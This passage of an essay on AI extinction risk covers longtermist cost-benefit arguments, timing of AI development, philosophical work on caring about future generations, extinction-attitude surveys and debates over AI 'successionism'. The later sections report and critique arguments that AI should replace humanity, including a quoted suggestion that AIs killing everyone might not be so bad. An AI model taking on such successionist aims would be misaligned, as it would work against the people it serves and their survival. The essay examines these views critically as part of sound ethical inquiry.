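In the last row, people live on 1.5% of their usual income for ten years to lower the risk by another sixth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would vote for. Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies.

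They think governments can reject such policies and still remove most of the risk that money can remove, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Each measure also makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second removes only a quarter of a point.

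The table fits this argument, since the first 15.8% of output removes two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones built diminishing returns into his formula, and alignment may not work that way. If researchers had to complete a huge project before any of it was useful, a budget that seemed sensible when considering only present people could buy almost no safety, while the extra money justified by future generations could be enough to finish the project.

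People can also care about humanity's future without thinking it worth almost any sacrifice. In a later discussion, Alexander said his own longtermism rested on the idea that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count such concerns by asking how much citizens would pay to act on them. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so their value lies almost entirely in the generations that might follow.

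### Which cause to put first

A donor with limited money has to ask whether AI safety is worth funding and whether it is better than the alternatives. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* makes this comparison, counting only present lives and converting benefits to animals into an equivalent number of human lives.

| Cause | Rough cost of saving one life |
|---|---|
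| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing a catastrophic pandemic | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as mosquito nets | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland started from an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed thirty years of spending and a total risk of 10%. On those assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save eight million people on average, or one for every $375.

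At face value, this supports Alexander. At that rate, $30 million would cut the risk by ten in a million, ten times what he needed. But Lifland thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so AI's twelvefold advantage over mosquito nets was not conclusive. His pandemic estimate shows how rough the figures are. The paper he started from implied a cost of about $104,000 per life but described its estimate as conservative, so he used a figure about a hundred times lower.

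One commenter guessed that later donations do 10 to 100 times less good than the first ones, which would raise the cost of saving a life through AI safety to between $3,750 and $37,500. AI safety would still be slightly better than mosquito nets at the lower figure, but about eight times worse at the higher one. Another commenter pointed out that some people now alive will have died by the time a catastrophe happens, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. These effects matter a good deal for risks spread over a century, but much less if the danger from AI comes within ten years.

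Lifland can be right, and so can Shulman and Thornley, because they compare prevention with different alternatives. On a cautious estimate, the $400 billion package would save at least five million lives worldwide, at about $80,000 each. The cost per American life saved is about $2.2 million, which is cheap for a government that values each one at $7 million or more. But a donor who cares equally about everyone could save about eighteen times as many people by giving the same money to mosquito-net charities, if they could use that much.

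Counting future generations could tip this close comparison clearly in favor of preventing extinction, because it makes extinction far worse than the same number of separate deaths. The conclusion still requires that work to prevent extinction does some good and that other causes don't have equally lasting effects. Alexandrie and Eden's objection applies to the second requirement.

Concern for future people also affects which catastrophe to prevent first. In a Twitter exchange that Lifland reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether it wasn't enough to say that unaligned AI could kill everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that it depended on the alternative. He reasoned that the worst nuclear war might kill one or two billion people and extinction would kill eight billion, so extinction is only four to eight times worse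 for people alive today, but far worse if everyone who might live later counts too. Buterin also thought that even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave enough survivors for civilization to recover, while AI would kill everyone.

Ord's estimates lead to a similar change in priorities. He thinks full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century, but only a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Preventing such a war is therefore an excellent way to save people alive today, but a longtermist would probably move some of the money to work on AI and pandemics.

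### How long to delay AI

Counting future generations matters most when deciding how long to delay AI. For people now alive, a three-day delay like Anthropic's is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 16,000. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, which counts future generations, a reduction of about one in 120 billion would be enough if humanity's future lasts a billion years.

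A longtermist still has reason not to wait millions of years to launch advanced AI, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in AI safety no longer outweighs this background danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply an existential risk of about 0.03% a year.

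Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 49 years, until the risk is 0.3%. By then, roughly half the people now alive would have died. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who counts only present people should wait 9.4 years.

The gap between the two waits is smaller if waiting is more dangerous or safety research is faster. If other threats carried a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the longtermist's best wait would fall to about 17 years. If research instead removed 90% of the AI risk each year, the two waits would be 3.6 and 1.7 years. Bostrom planned to include a full analysis of timing from the impersonal perspective but left it for future work.

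Some people have good reason to be very cautious even if they don't give future generations full weight. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a benevolent planner should accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, so the planner does not care equally about every later generation. Jones also found that people who would gain only wealth from AI should accept only a low risk, and for them a long delay may be reasonable. But if superintelligence would give people now alive many extra centuries of life, a delay of several decades is hard to justify without counting later generations, unless the danger is very high and falls slowly.

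## Do people care whether humanity outlives them?

The case for delaying superintelligence by several decades depends mostly on people who will be born after nearly everyone now alive has died. Philosophers can argue that those people should count without showing that anyone cares much about them. Scheffler (2012) argued in *The Afterlife*, the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that most people care about them far more than they realise. He doesn't believe in personal survival after death, and uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death.

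### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose a woman knows that she will live a normal lifespan and die peacefully, and that thirty days later an asteroid will destroy the Earth. Scheffler expects that most people in her place would be dismayed, and that hardly anyone would be indifferent or try to work out whether the end of all human suffering makes up for the end of all human joy. The thought of the asteroid would not distress her if she didn't already care about what happens after her death, so her dismay can't be just a dislike of having to think about it.

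He then asks what she would do with the rest of her life. If she is looking for a cure for cancer, she may well stop, because the cure could be decades away and would help people only briefly. She would have less reason to reform an institution or put up a building, and probably less wish to have children. Novelists and historians might lose heart too, since they write for readers. The pursuit of comfort and pleasure would change least. People already take on long-term projects knowing that they may die before seeing the results, and this doesn't make the work seem pointless to them, as the deaths of everyone else would.

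The asteroid also kills the woman's family and friends, which would horrify her even if the rest of humanity survived. To remove that complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet people sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler himself assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do, which he calls the afterlife conjecture.

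Scheffler's main argument compares the infertile world with the real one. In both, everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and in the real world nobody treats this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born, yet people there regard their situation as a catastrophe. He concludes that, in certain respects, the birth of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

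Scheffler limits his claim considerably with the words "in certain respects." He accepts that many people are terrified of dying. He means that they can still find their lives worthwhile while expecting to die, but would find this much harder if they expected humanity to end.

Scheffler considers two selfish explanations for the despair. One is that the people in the novel are upset because their expectations were overturned, as anyone would be who discovered in middle age that he was mortal. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel much better. The other is that the youngest would grow old with nobody to look after them. He replies that the prospect would still be catastrophic even if robots could provide all the care they needed. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on his own sense of how people would feel.

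### Needing successors and caring about them

The despair that Scheffler predicts could be selfish in one person and unselfish in another, depending on what each was trying to do. A novelist who stops writing because nobody will read her may be upset about her book and not about the people who would have read it. The cancer researcher wanted to spare other people pain, much of it after her own death, so she must have cared about strangers before she heard of the asteroid.

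Scheffler largely agrees. He says his argument shows that people depend on future generations more than they suppose, which is different from being more strongly motivated to help them. He also imagines having to choose between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person left on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but thinks it would be misleading to call this altruism, because a life alone would contain almost nothing he values. He would rather die along with everyone else than live that life.

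Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a better test. In his version, the person who chooses the longer life grows old among other people, and humanity dies out when he dies. Anyone who gives up the extra years can't be doing so to avoid loneliness, but he might be doing so because those years would feel empty without a future to work for. According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a reader's notes on his published comments, Kolodny thinks people would sincerely see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival, but he also suggests that this concern may ultimately be egoistic.

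One of Scheffler's examples rules out the crudest form of egoism. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to cure the despair of the infertile world, either by giving humanity a future again or by handing out a drug that makes people believe it has one. Someone who wanted only to feel that her work mattered should be equally happy with the drug. Scheffler thinks most people would not be, which seems right. But the novelist might refuse the drug because she wants real readers, which is still a wish about her own book.

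Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that concern for humanity's future is partly a concern to survive oneself. People want to leave traces, such as children, works of art and other people's memories of them. He borrows Derek Parfit's theory that a person's survival consists of links between earlier and later experiences. Death breaks the direct links, such as a woman's own memories of her childhood, but leaves indirect ones, such as the things other people do because of her advice. If Parfit is right, she partly survives for as long as she influences people. Even if he is wrong, the wish to survive in this way could explain why she wants humanity to continue.

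Altshuler acknowledges that people may have other reasons. His explanation works best for the century or so after a person's death, since very few people leave a recognisable trace for longer than that. It doesn't fit someone who would be content if humanity flourished but completely forgot her.

### Would people really despair?

The philosopher Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler in the same book, accepts that news of humanity's end would be deeply unsettling at first. But she sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it", since they could still make beautiful things, learn and help each other. This is mainly a claim about how people ought to react, so it doesn't show that Scheffler's prediction is wrong.

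If Wolf is right that people depend less on future generations than Scheffler thinks, unselfish concern would be easier to recognise. A woman in the infertile world who still enjoys her work and friends, but grieves that there will be no more people, can't be grieving because her own life has lost its point.

Harry Frankfurt also doubts that so much would lose its value. According to Oxford University Press's study outline of his reply, *How the Afterlife Matters*, he thinks people value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their own sake, and he expects them to react to the end of humanity in different ways. He thinks a painter could be enormously satisfied by a marvellous painting even if nobody would be left to admire it after the thirty days. Altshuler answers that a person can think an activity valuable and still have no motivation to do it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded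 on an island that the sea will submerge soon after Frankfurt's death, and doubts that Frankfurt would write a reply to Scheffler there.

Frankfurt also questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is altruistic, since people may have it only because natural selection gave it to them. This is his weaker objection, because evolution presumably also explains why parents love their children and, as Scheffler had pointed out, that doesn't show their love isn't real.

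These writers are all guessing how people would behave in a situation nobody has faced, and Scheffler cites no psychological research to support his prediction.

### Which loss is worse?

Even if everyone in an infertile world would despair, Scheffler's conclusion might not follow. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that people in that world lack both very long lives and successors, while people in the real world lack only very long lives. Comparing the two worlds shows how bad it is for mortal people to lose their successors, but not whether they would rather have successors or live much longer themselves.

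Hiller explains the mistake with a traveller crossing a desert who has a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having either kind alone is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because she will die. If the apples rot, she loses 10, and if the oranges then rot too, she loses another 100. This doesn't mean she values oranges ten times as much as apples, because the figures would have been reversed if the oranges had rotted first.

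People may accept dying because humanity will go on, and they might accept humanity's end if they themselves could keep living. To find out which they care about more, researchers would have to offer them one without the other. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose extremely long lives for the present generation over the existence of future ones. He admits this is a guess and thinks philosophers should work with social scientists to settle the question.

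Altshuler raises a related objection, that people have always known they will die and so choose careers and projects that suit a mortal life. Unsurprisingly, the knowledge doesn't ruin those projects. A fairer comparison with the infertile world would be a race of immortals who suddenly learned they were going to die. Their plans would probably collapse too.

These objections matter more for AI than for most other dangers. Scheffler could assume that everyone now alive would soon be dead, but a superintelligence that reversed ageing would change that. People with a real prospect of living for a thousand years might stop being calm about death, and might care less about who came after them. Scheffler thinks immortality would be undesirable because the things people value depend on life having an end. But a thousand-year life still has an end, so his argument gives no clear reason to turn one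 down.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hiller cites a large body of economic research finding that people give much less weight to benefits in the distant future, and thinks humanity's record on climate change suggests the same. But psychologists have studied what Erik Erikson called generativity, a concern for later generations that tends to grow with age. Erikson traced it partly to the wish to leave a legacy, so it may combine selfish and unselfish motives.

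### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 Americans, 78% of whom called human extinction bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, respondents averaged 6.0 out of 7. These answers don't show whom they were worried about.

The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit's smaller war killed 99%, but Schubert and colleagues chose 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues say that people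 who chose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

Participants were randomly assigned to one version of the question. Apart from the plain version, there were four others:

- The victims were zebras instead of people.
- The catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile, and killed nobody.
- A short reminder asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.
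- Participants learned that, unless everyone died, humanity would go on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The students and the last group answered only two versions.

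| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people could still care about humanity's future despite the low figures for the plain version. The smaller catastrophe would kill about 6.6 billion people today, and extinction another 1.6 billion. Someone who counted deaths and also gave weight to humanity's future would find extinction uniquely bad only if she valued that future at more than 4.9 billion present lives. If she valued it at four billion, she would care about it a great deal and still agree with the majority.

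The answers also don't separate selfish people from those who care about everyone now alive. A selfish person who had no idea who would survive would face an 80% chance of death in the smaller catastrophe and only 20 percentage points more in the larger one, so he would also think the smaller catastrophe made the bigger difference.

The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world and the best evidence here of concern about more than people's deaths. If 80% of people became sterile, the rest could still have children, so humanity could continue. Anyone who shared Scheffler's reaction would presumably think total sterility was far worse. In Britain 47% did, twice as many as in the plain version. In the United States 29% did, and the difference from the plain version was not quite statistically significant. So a substantial minority cared a great deal about humanity continuing,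 but most people did not react as Scheffler might have expected. The test is imperfect, since partial sterility would also disappoint billions of people who wanted children, and participants judged how bad the outcome was without saying whether it would demoralize them.

The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. It was only a few sentences long, which suggests that many people don't think of the future when they consider extinction, but would give it weight if they did. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

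Promising participants a happy future had the largest effect. This drew attention to the future and also changed the scenario, because participants no longer had to wonder whether the survivors would recover or whether their descendants would have good lives. In the earlier survey, too, people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. Someone who gives extinction little extra weight may therefore be pessimistic about the future rather than selfish.

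Among people who put existential risk first, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, even without a reminder. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. That is possible, but they recruited these participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably met the argument before. The participants may have joined for some other reason and come to this judgement afterwards.

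### Concern without priority

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two-thirds of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either country said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The most popular reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two concern much more than the participants' own deaths.

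When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The rankings of extinction varied more than random rankings would have, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

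Neglect of future generations alone doesn't easily explain the low average ranking. The typical American in these surveys put the chance of extinction this century at about 5%. A 5% chance amounts to about 410 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. Yet the typical American said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. In China, the typical estimate was 15% and the required chance was 40%.

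Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a single city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction clearer. The probability of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. In the other, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Neither exercise made people give extinction more priority over issues such as healthcare and education.

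These exercises dealt with numbers and odds, so a vivid description of future generations might work better. But the results are a reason not to read too much into the effect of Schubert and colleagues' reminder. A campaigner who describes the long future that AI could destroy will probably persuade some listeners that extinction is worse than they thought, but those listeners may still want the government to spend its money on hospitals.

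Scheffler's argument also doesn't cover the whole future that longtermists have in mind. He observes that almost nobody despairs because the universe will end in billions of years. He thinks people need only expect humanity to last for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths. Someone with this concern would have good reason to oppose an AI that might kill everyone in 2040 or 2140, but much less reason to accept large sacrifices now so that humanity could last ten million years instead of one million.

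Neither set of studies included a choice between a much longer life for oneself and a future for humanity. The choice Kolodny describes is similar, and a survey could easily adapt it to make the comparison Hiller says is missing.

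## Is the concern for human beings or for what they value?

People who say that humanity must not go extinct may want human beings to continue, or they may want the future to contain what is good, such as happiness, friendship and art, whoever lives in it. Scheffler's asteroid would defeat both wishes, so his readers never have to decide which they hold, but AI could satisfy one without the other.

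Suppose people have fewer and fewer children over the next two centuries, and machines that can feel gradually take over their work and cities. Nobody dies early, and the machines love one another, write music and are much happier than people ever were. This outcome would satisfy someone who wanted a good future, but not someone who wanted humanity to continue.

### Dying out and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Someone can dread the pain of dying and feel nothing about no longer existing, and the same is true for a species. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about the state that follows:

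- On equivalence views, it adds nothing. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about.
- On further-loss views, it is bad in itself or because of what can never happen afterwards, such as happy lives or the completion of science.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better than continuing to exist, for instance because human suffering would end. Most people who think this still oppose killing anyone.

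Torres imagines a superintelligence so persuasive that it convinces everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. If people made this choice freely, an equivalence theorist would have no objection, but a further-loss theorist would consider it a colossal tragedy. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, adds that knowing the end was coming could cause a special kind of despair. An equivalence theorist can therefore count the misery that Scheffler predicts, but only as a harm to the last generation.

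All this assumes that nothing worth calling human survives. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, a superintelligence that killed all eight billion people would not have caused human extinction, because it would be intelligent and come from Earth. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. They could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe. But two people who agree that "human extinction should be avoided" may disagree completely about whether machines should replace *Homo sapiens*.

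The next table separates three concerns by applying each of them, on its own, to four possible futures.

| Concern only for | AI kills everyone, and nothing that feels comes after | AI kills everyone, and happy machines come after | People freely stop having children, and happy machines come after | People keep the Earth, and unfeeling machines take the rest of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
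| Everyone now alive | Terrible | Terrible | No objection | No objection |
| The human species | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible | Acceptable |
| A good future, whoever lives in it | Terrible | Possibly very good, despite the killing | Possibly very good | A huge loss |

### The case for a successor

Some technologists argue that people should welcome intelligent machines, Moravec's "mind children", as heirs. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody can act for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or people enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed humanity as it is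 now.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that succession will happen. Death is also inevitable, and few people think that is a reason to welcome it. Sutton welcomes succession because he thinks that, from "the point of view of the universe", designed minds are a great new stage after stars, planets and life. He also thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and anyone would worry about handing power to a generation of them.

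Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. That fits badly with a remark of his quoted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, he imagines AIs that take over and "kill us all", and asks whether that would be so bad.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, starts from a more ordinary moral principle, that people have a strong reason to make the world much better for future generations if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He thinks it plausible that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose, including traits that make for better lives than human ones. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to these creatures.

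This is hard to answer on the impersonal view, at least in the form that adds up the value of every life regardless of whose it is. Replacing us could increase the total even if our successors had worse lives than ours. If a digital mind were a hundredth as happy as a person but used a thousandth of the resources, replacing people with such minds would multiply total happiness by ten. *Eigenism* (2026) calls this "the temptation of replacement" and compares it to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

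*Eigenism* tries to avoid the conclusion by giving most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. A billion interchangeable AIs would then count for much less than a billion people with their own friends and histories. This helps keep copies from outweighing people, but it wouldn't protect people from AIs that were each more distinctive than any human being.

Supporters of replacement, often called successionists, have some influence in the industry. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attendance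 doesn't show agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

Successionists also disagree about how far they would go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to digital species replacing humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* criticizes successionists for often defending a modest claim, that some kind of succession may one day be desirable, and then acting as if they had established a much stronger one, that whatever succession happens by default will be good. The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who uses Faggella's question as a reason to hurry. His argument applies only if the successor is worthy, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

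### Hanson on strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future itself. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argues that our descendants would have alien values even if nobody built AI:

- Human cultures can take very different forms.
- Over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

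At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. People could live to see a world run by humans more powerful than themselves, with values they found incomprehensible. Hanson compares this with the scenario in which one AI suddenly improves itself and takes over. He sees three main differences in the AI scenario: the descendants are made of metal, the change is faster, and a single AI is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied that he had left out another difference, that "all humans die".

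In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defines genes broadly, as whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and argues that in humans these are now mostly cultural. AIs that learn to value laughter, friendship and democracy from people will pass on human genes in this sense. So he thinks anyone who instinctively wants to fight AIs is making an evolutionary mistake, like someone on Earth who forbids space travel because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber those who stayed.

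The weakness of this argument is that natural selection explains what people tend to want, but not what they should want. A couple who hope for grandchildren won't be satisfied with a chatbot, even if it has their sense of humour and some of their culture.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes Hanson's challenge seriously but thinks it misses much of the worry. He thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values similar to ours because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. He adds that laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the physical power. And if future humans would create a world that seemed worthless to us even after careful thought, he argues, that would be a reason to try to influence their values too, rather than to stop worrying about AI.

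Carlsmith separates the problem of securing a good future from the problem of "notkilleveryone", or preventing AI from killing everyone. Hanson's comparison of AIs to human descendants is mostly about the first problem. It is a reason for people to ask whether they would object to strange values as much in their great-grandchildren as in a machine, but it is no reason to worry less about being killed.

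Hanson reported that most people who responded to him worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They assumed humans would always share more of their values, and he says they couldn't explain why. Their worry might come from loyalty to their own species or from a belief about which minds are likely to be kind. One would have to ask them about AIs and humans with equally strange values to tell which.

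### Yudkowsky and Soares on caring about all minds

Some people who warn about AI say they care about more than their own species. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds that run on transistors and minds whose values are nothing like their own, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence someday. They also think a future locked into the values of present-day humans would be dystopian.

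They oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect the result to be bad by almost anyone's standards. A superintelligence might not be conscious. If it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, because most possible minds don't value variety or the happiness of others. It would then use up the resources that more generous civilizations could have lived on. People who love strange and diverse futures should therefore refuse to hand all power to a mind that doesn't share this love.

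Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer who values complexity is reassured that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns every human being for fuel, destroys young alien civilizations and covers galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two speeches are alike, but nobody is there to watch them.

The answer works well against anyone who assumes that greater intelligence brings better values, but less well against Shiller, whose artificial creatures have good lives by assumption. Much of the dispute is therefore over the factual question of what kind of mind developers would create. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no real tension between protecting people now alive and protecting the long-term future, because backing off from superintelligence serves both. That is true if their forecast is right, but the two aims would conflict if they came to expect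 a superintelligence that would kill everyone and then create a wonderful civilization.

They also say that killing everyone in such a bargain would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and they compare people who would do it for the sake of their vision to supervillains. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that humanity's death might not be so horrible if it gave birth to something greater. He now gives two reasons against extinction by AI, that nothing greater would come of it and that the people killed matter in themselves. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on the subject, Yudkowsky has made clear that his position doesn't depend on preserving biological humans.

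Someone who holds only the impersonal view has just the first of these reasons. They may devote their life to preventing an AI catastrophe and still be willing to let humanity end if they become convinced that its successors would live better.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Some people would object to replacement even if it were peaceful and the successors were wonderful. *Why I am not a successionist* admits that a theory of value in which only biological humans count would be hard to justify. It objects to replacement because its writer prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

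She does accept gradual change, if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. Apes evolved into humans in roughly this way. She contrasts this with a case in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. The llamas might make the world better, but the apes would have no reason to regard them as their future.

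She says biology hardwired this preference. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an instinct doesn't justify acting on it. But she was explaining what she cares about, and on reflection she could approve of her love for her family while rejecting an urge to hurt people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave this kind of loyalty a better defence. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains that Williams claimed only that human beings matter more to us, because he rejected the idea of a cosmic point of view from which anything matters. The qualities that critics say should count instead, rationality or the ability to feel, also matter only to those who value them. If this is right, Sutton's appeal to the "point of view of the universe" can't show that people ought to step aside, because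 there is no such point of view.

Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than people, who concluded that the universe would improve if they removed us. He thought a human who resisted would be showing loyalty to the species, much as members of a culture may resist others who want to absorb it. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that racists could defend their own loyalties in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists usually justify themselves with false claims about other groups, while "it's a human being" seems to need no further reason. This is a real difference, but Williams accepted that it doesn't rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

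Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider how much weight such loyalty deserves. They imagine a burning building from which only one of two victims can be saved. If the victims are a permanently unconscious human and a kind, intelligent alien, they think one should save the alien. If the human is conscious, it may be permissible to choose the human, because people share a long history. In their view, loyalty to humanity can break a tie between two persons but can't outweigh what each is owed as a person.

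That may be too weak to rule out a peaceful replacement that would bring enormous benefits. Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Someone with this bias might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to build a finer one in its place. Cohen's idea fits the refusal to replace humanity better than the burning building example does, since the successors don't exist yet and nobody has to rescue them. But he accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias.

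Even if loyalty to the species can't justify much, it can still motivate people, and it doesn't fit any of the usual motives. A woman who would die so that humanity could continue is not selfish. If she would choose a human future over a happier one full of machines, she is not impartial. Her concern also extends beyond people now alive, because she would object to humanity being peacefully replaced even if none of them were harmed.

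People who want an ordinary human future might not have to fight with those who want the best future for any kind of mind. A commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* proposed giving the first group everything within a billion light years and the second group everything beyond. If ships from Earth could reach about ten billion light years, as another commenter estimated, the human share would be a thousandth of the reachable space. One reply was that people today would still have to risk everything they care about for the other side's small chance of a utopia.

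## What do people who work on AI risk say moves them?

A person could work on AI risk to save her own life, her family, everyone now alive, future generations or the human species. Researchers have surveyed people in the field about their values and priorities, and a few people in the field have written about their own feelings. Most of the surveys measured something close to motive, such as compassion or a preferred cause, so inferring people's motives from them takes some guesswork.

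### Alignment researchers in 2024

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the discussion site LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The alignment researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most were under thirty, 84% were men, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. People who read these forums and fill in long questionnaires may not be typical of the field.

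The alignment researchers and the effective altruists answered questions measuring traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Compassion here means empathy, care for the vulnerable and treating people according to their needs. Both groups scored high on it, but the effective altruists scored significantly higher. The alignment researchers scored higher on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control.

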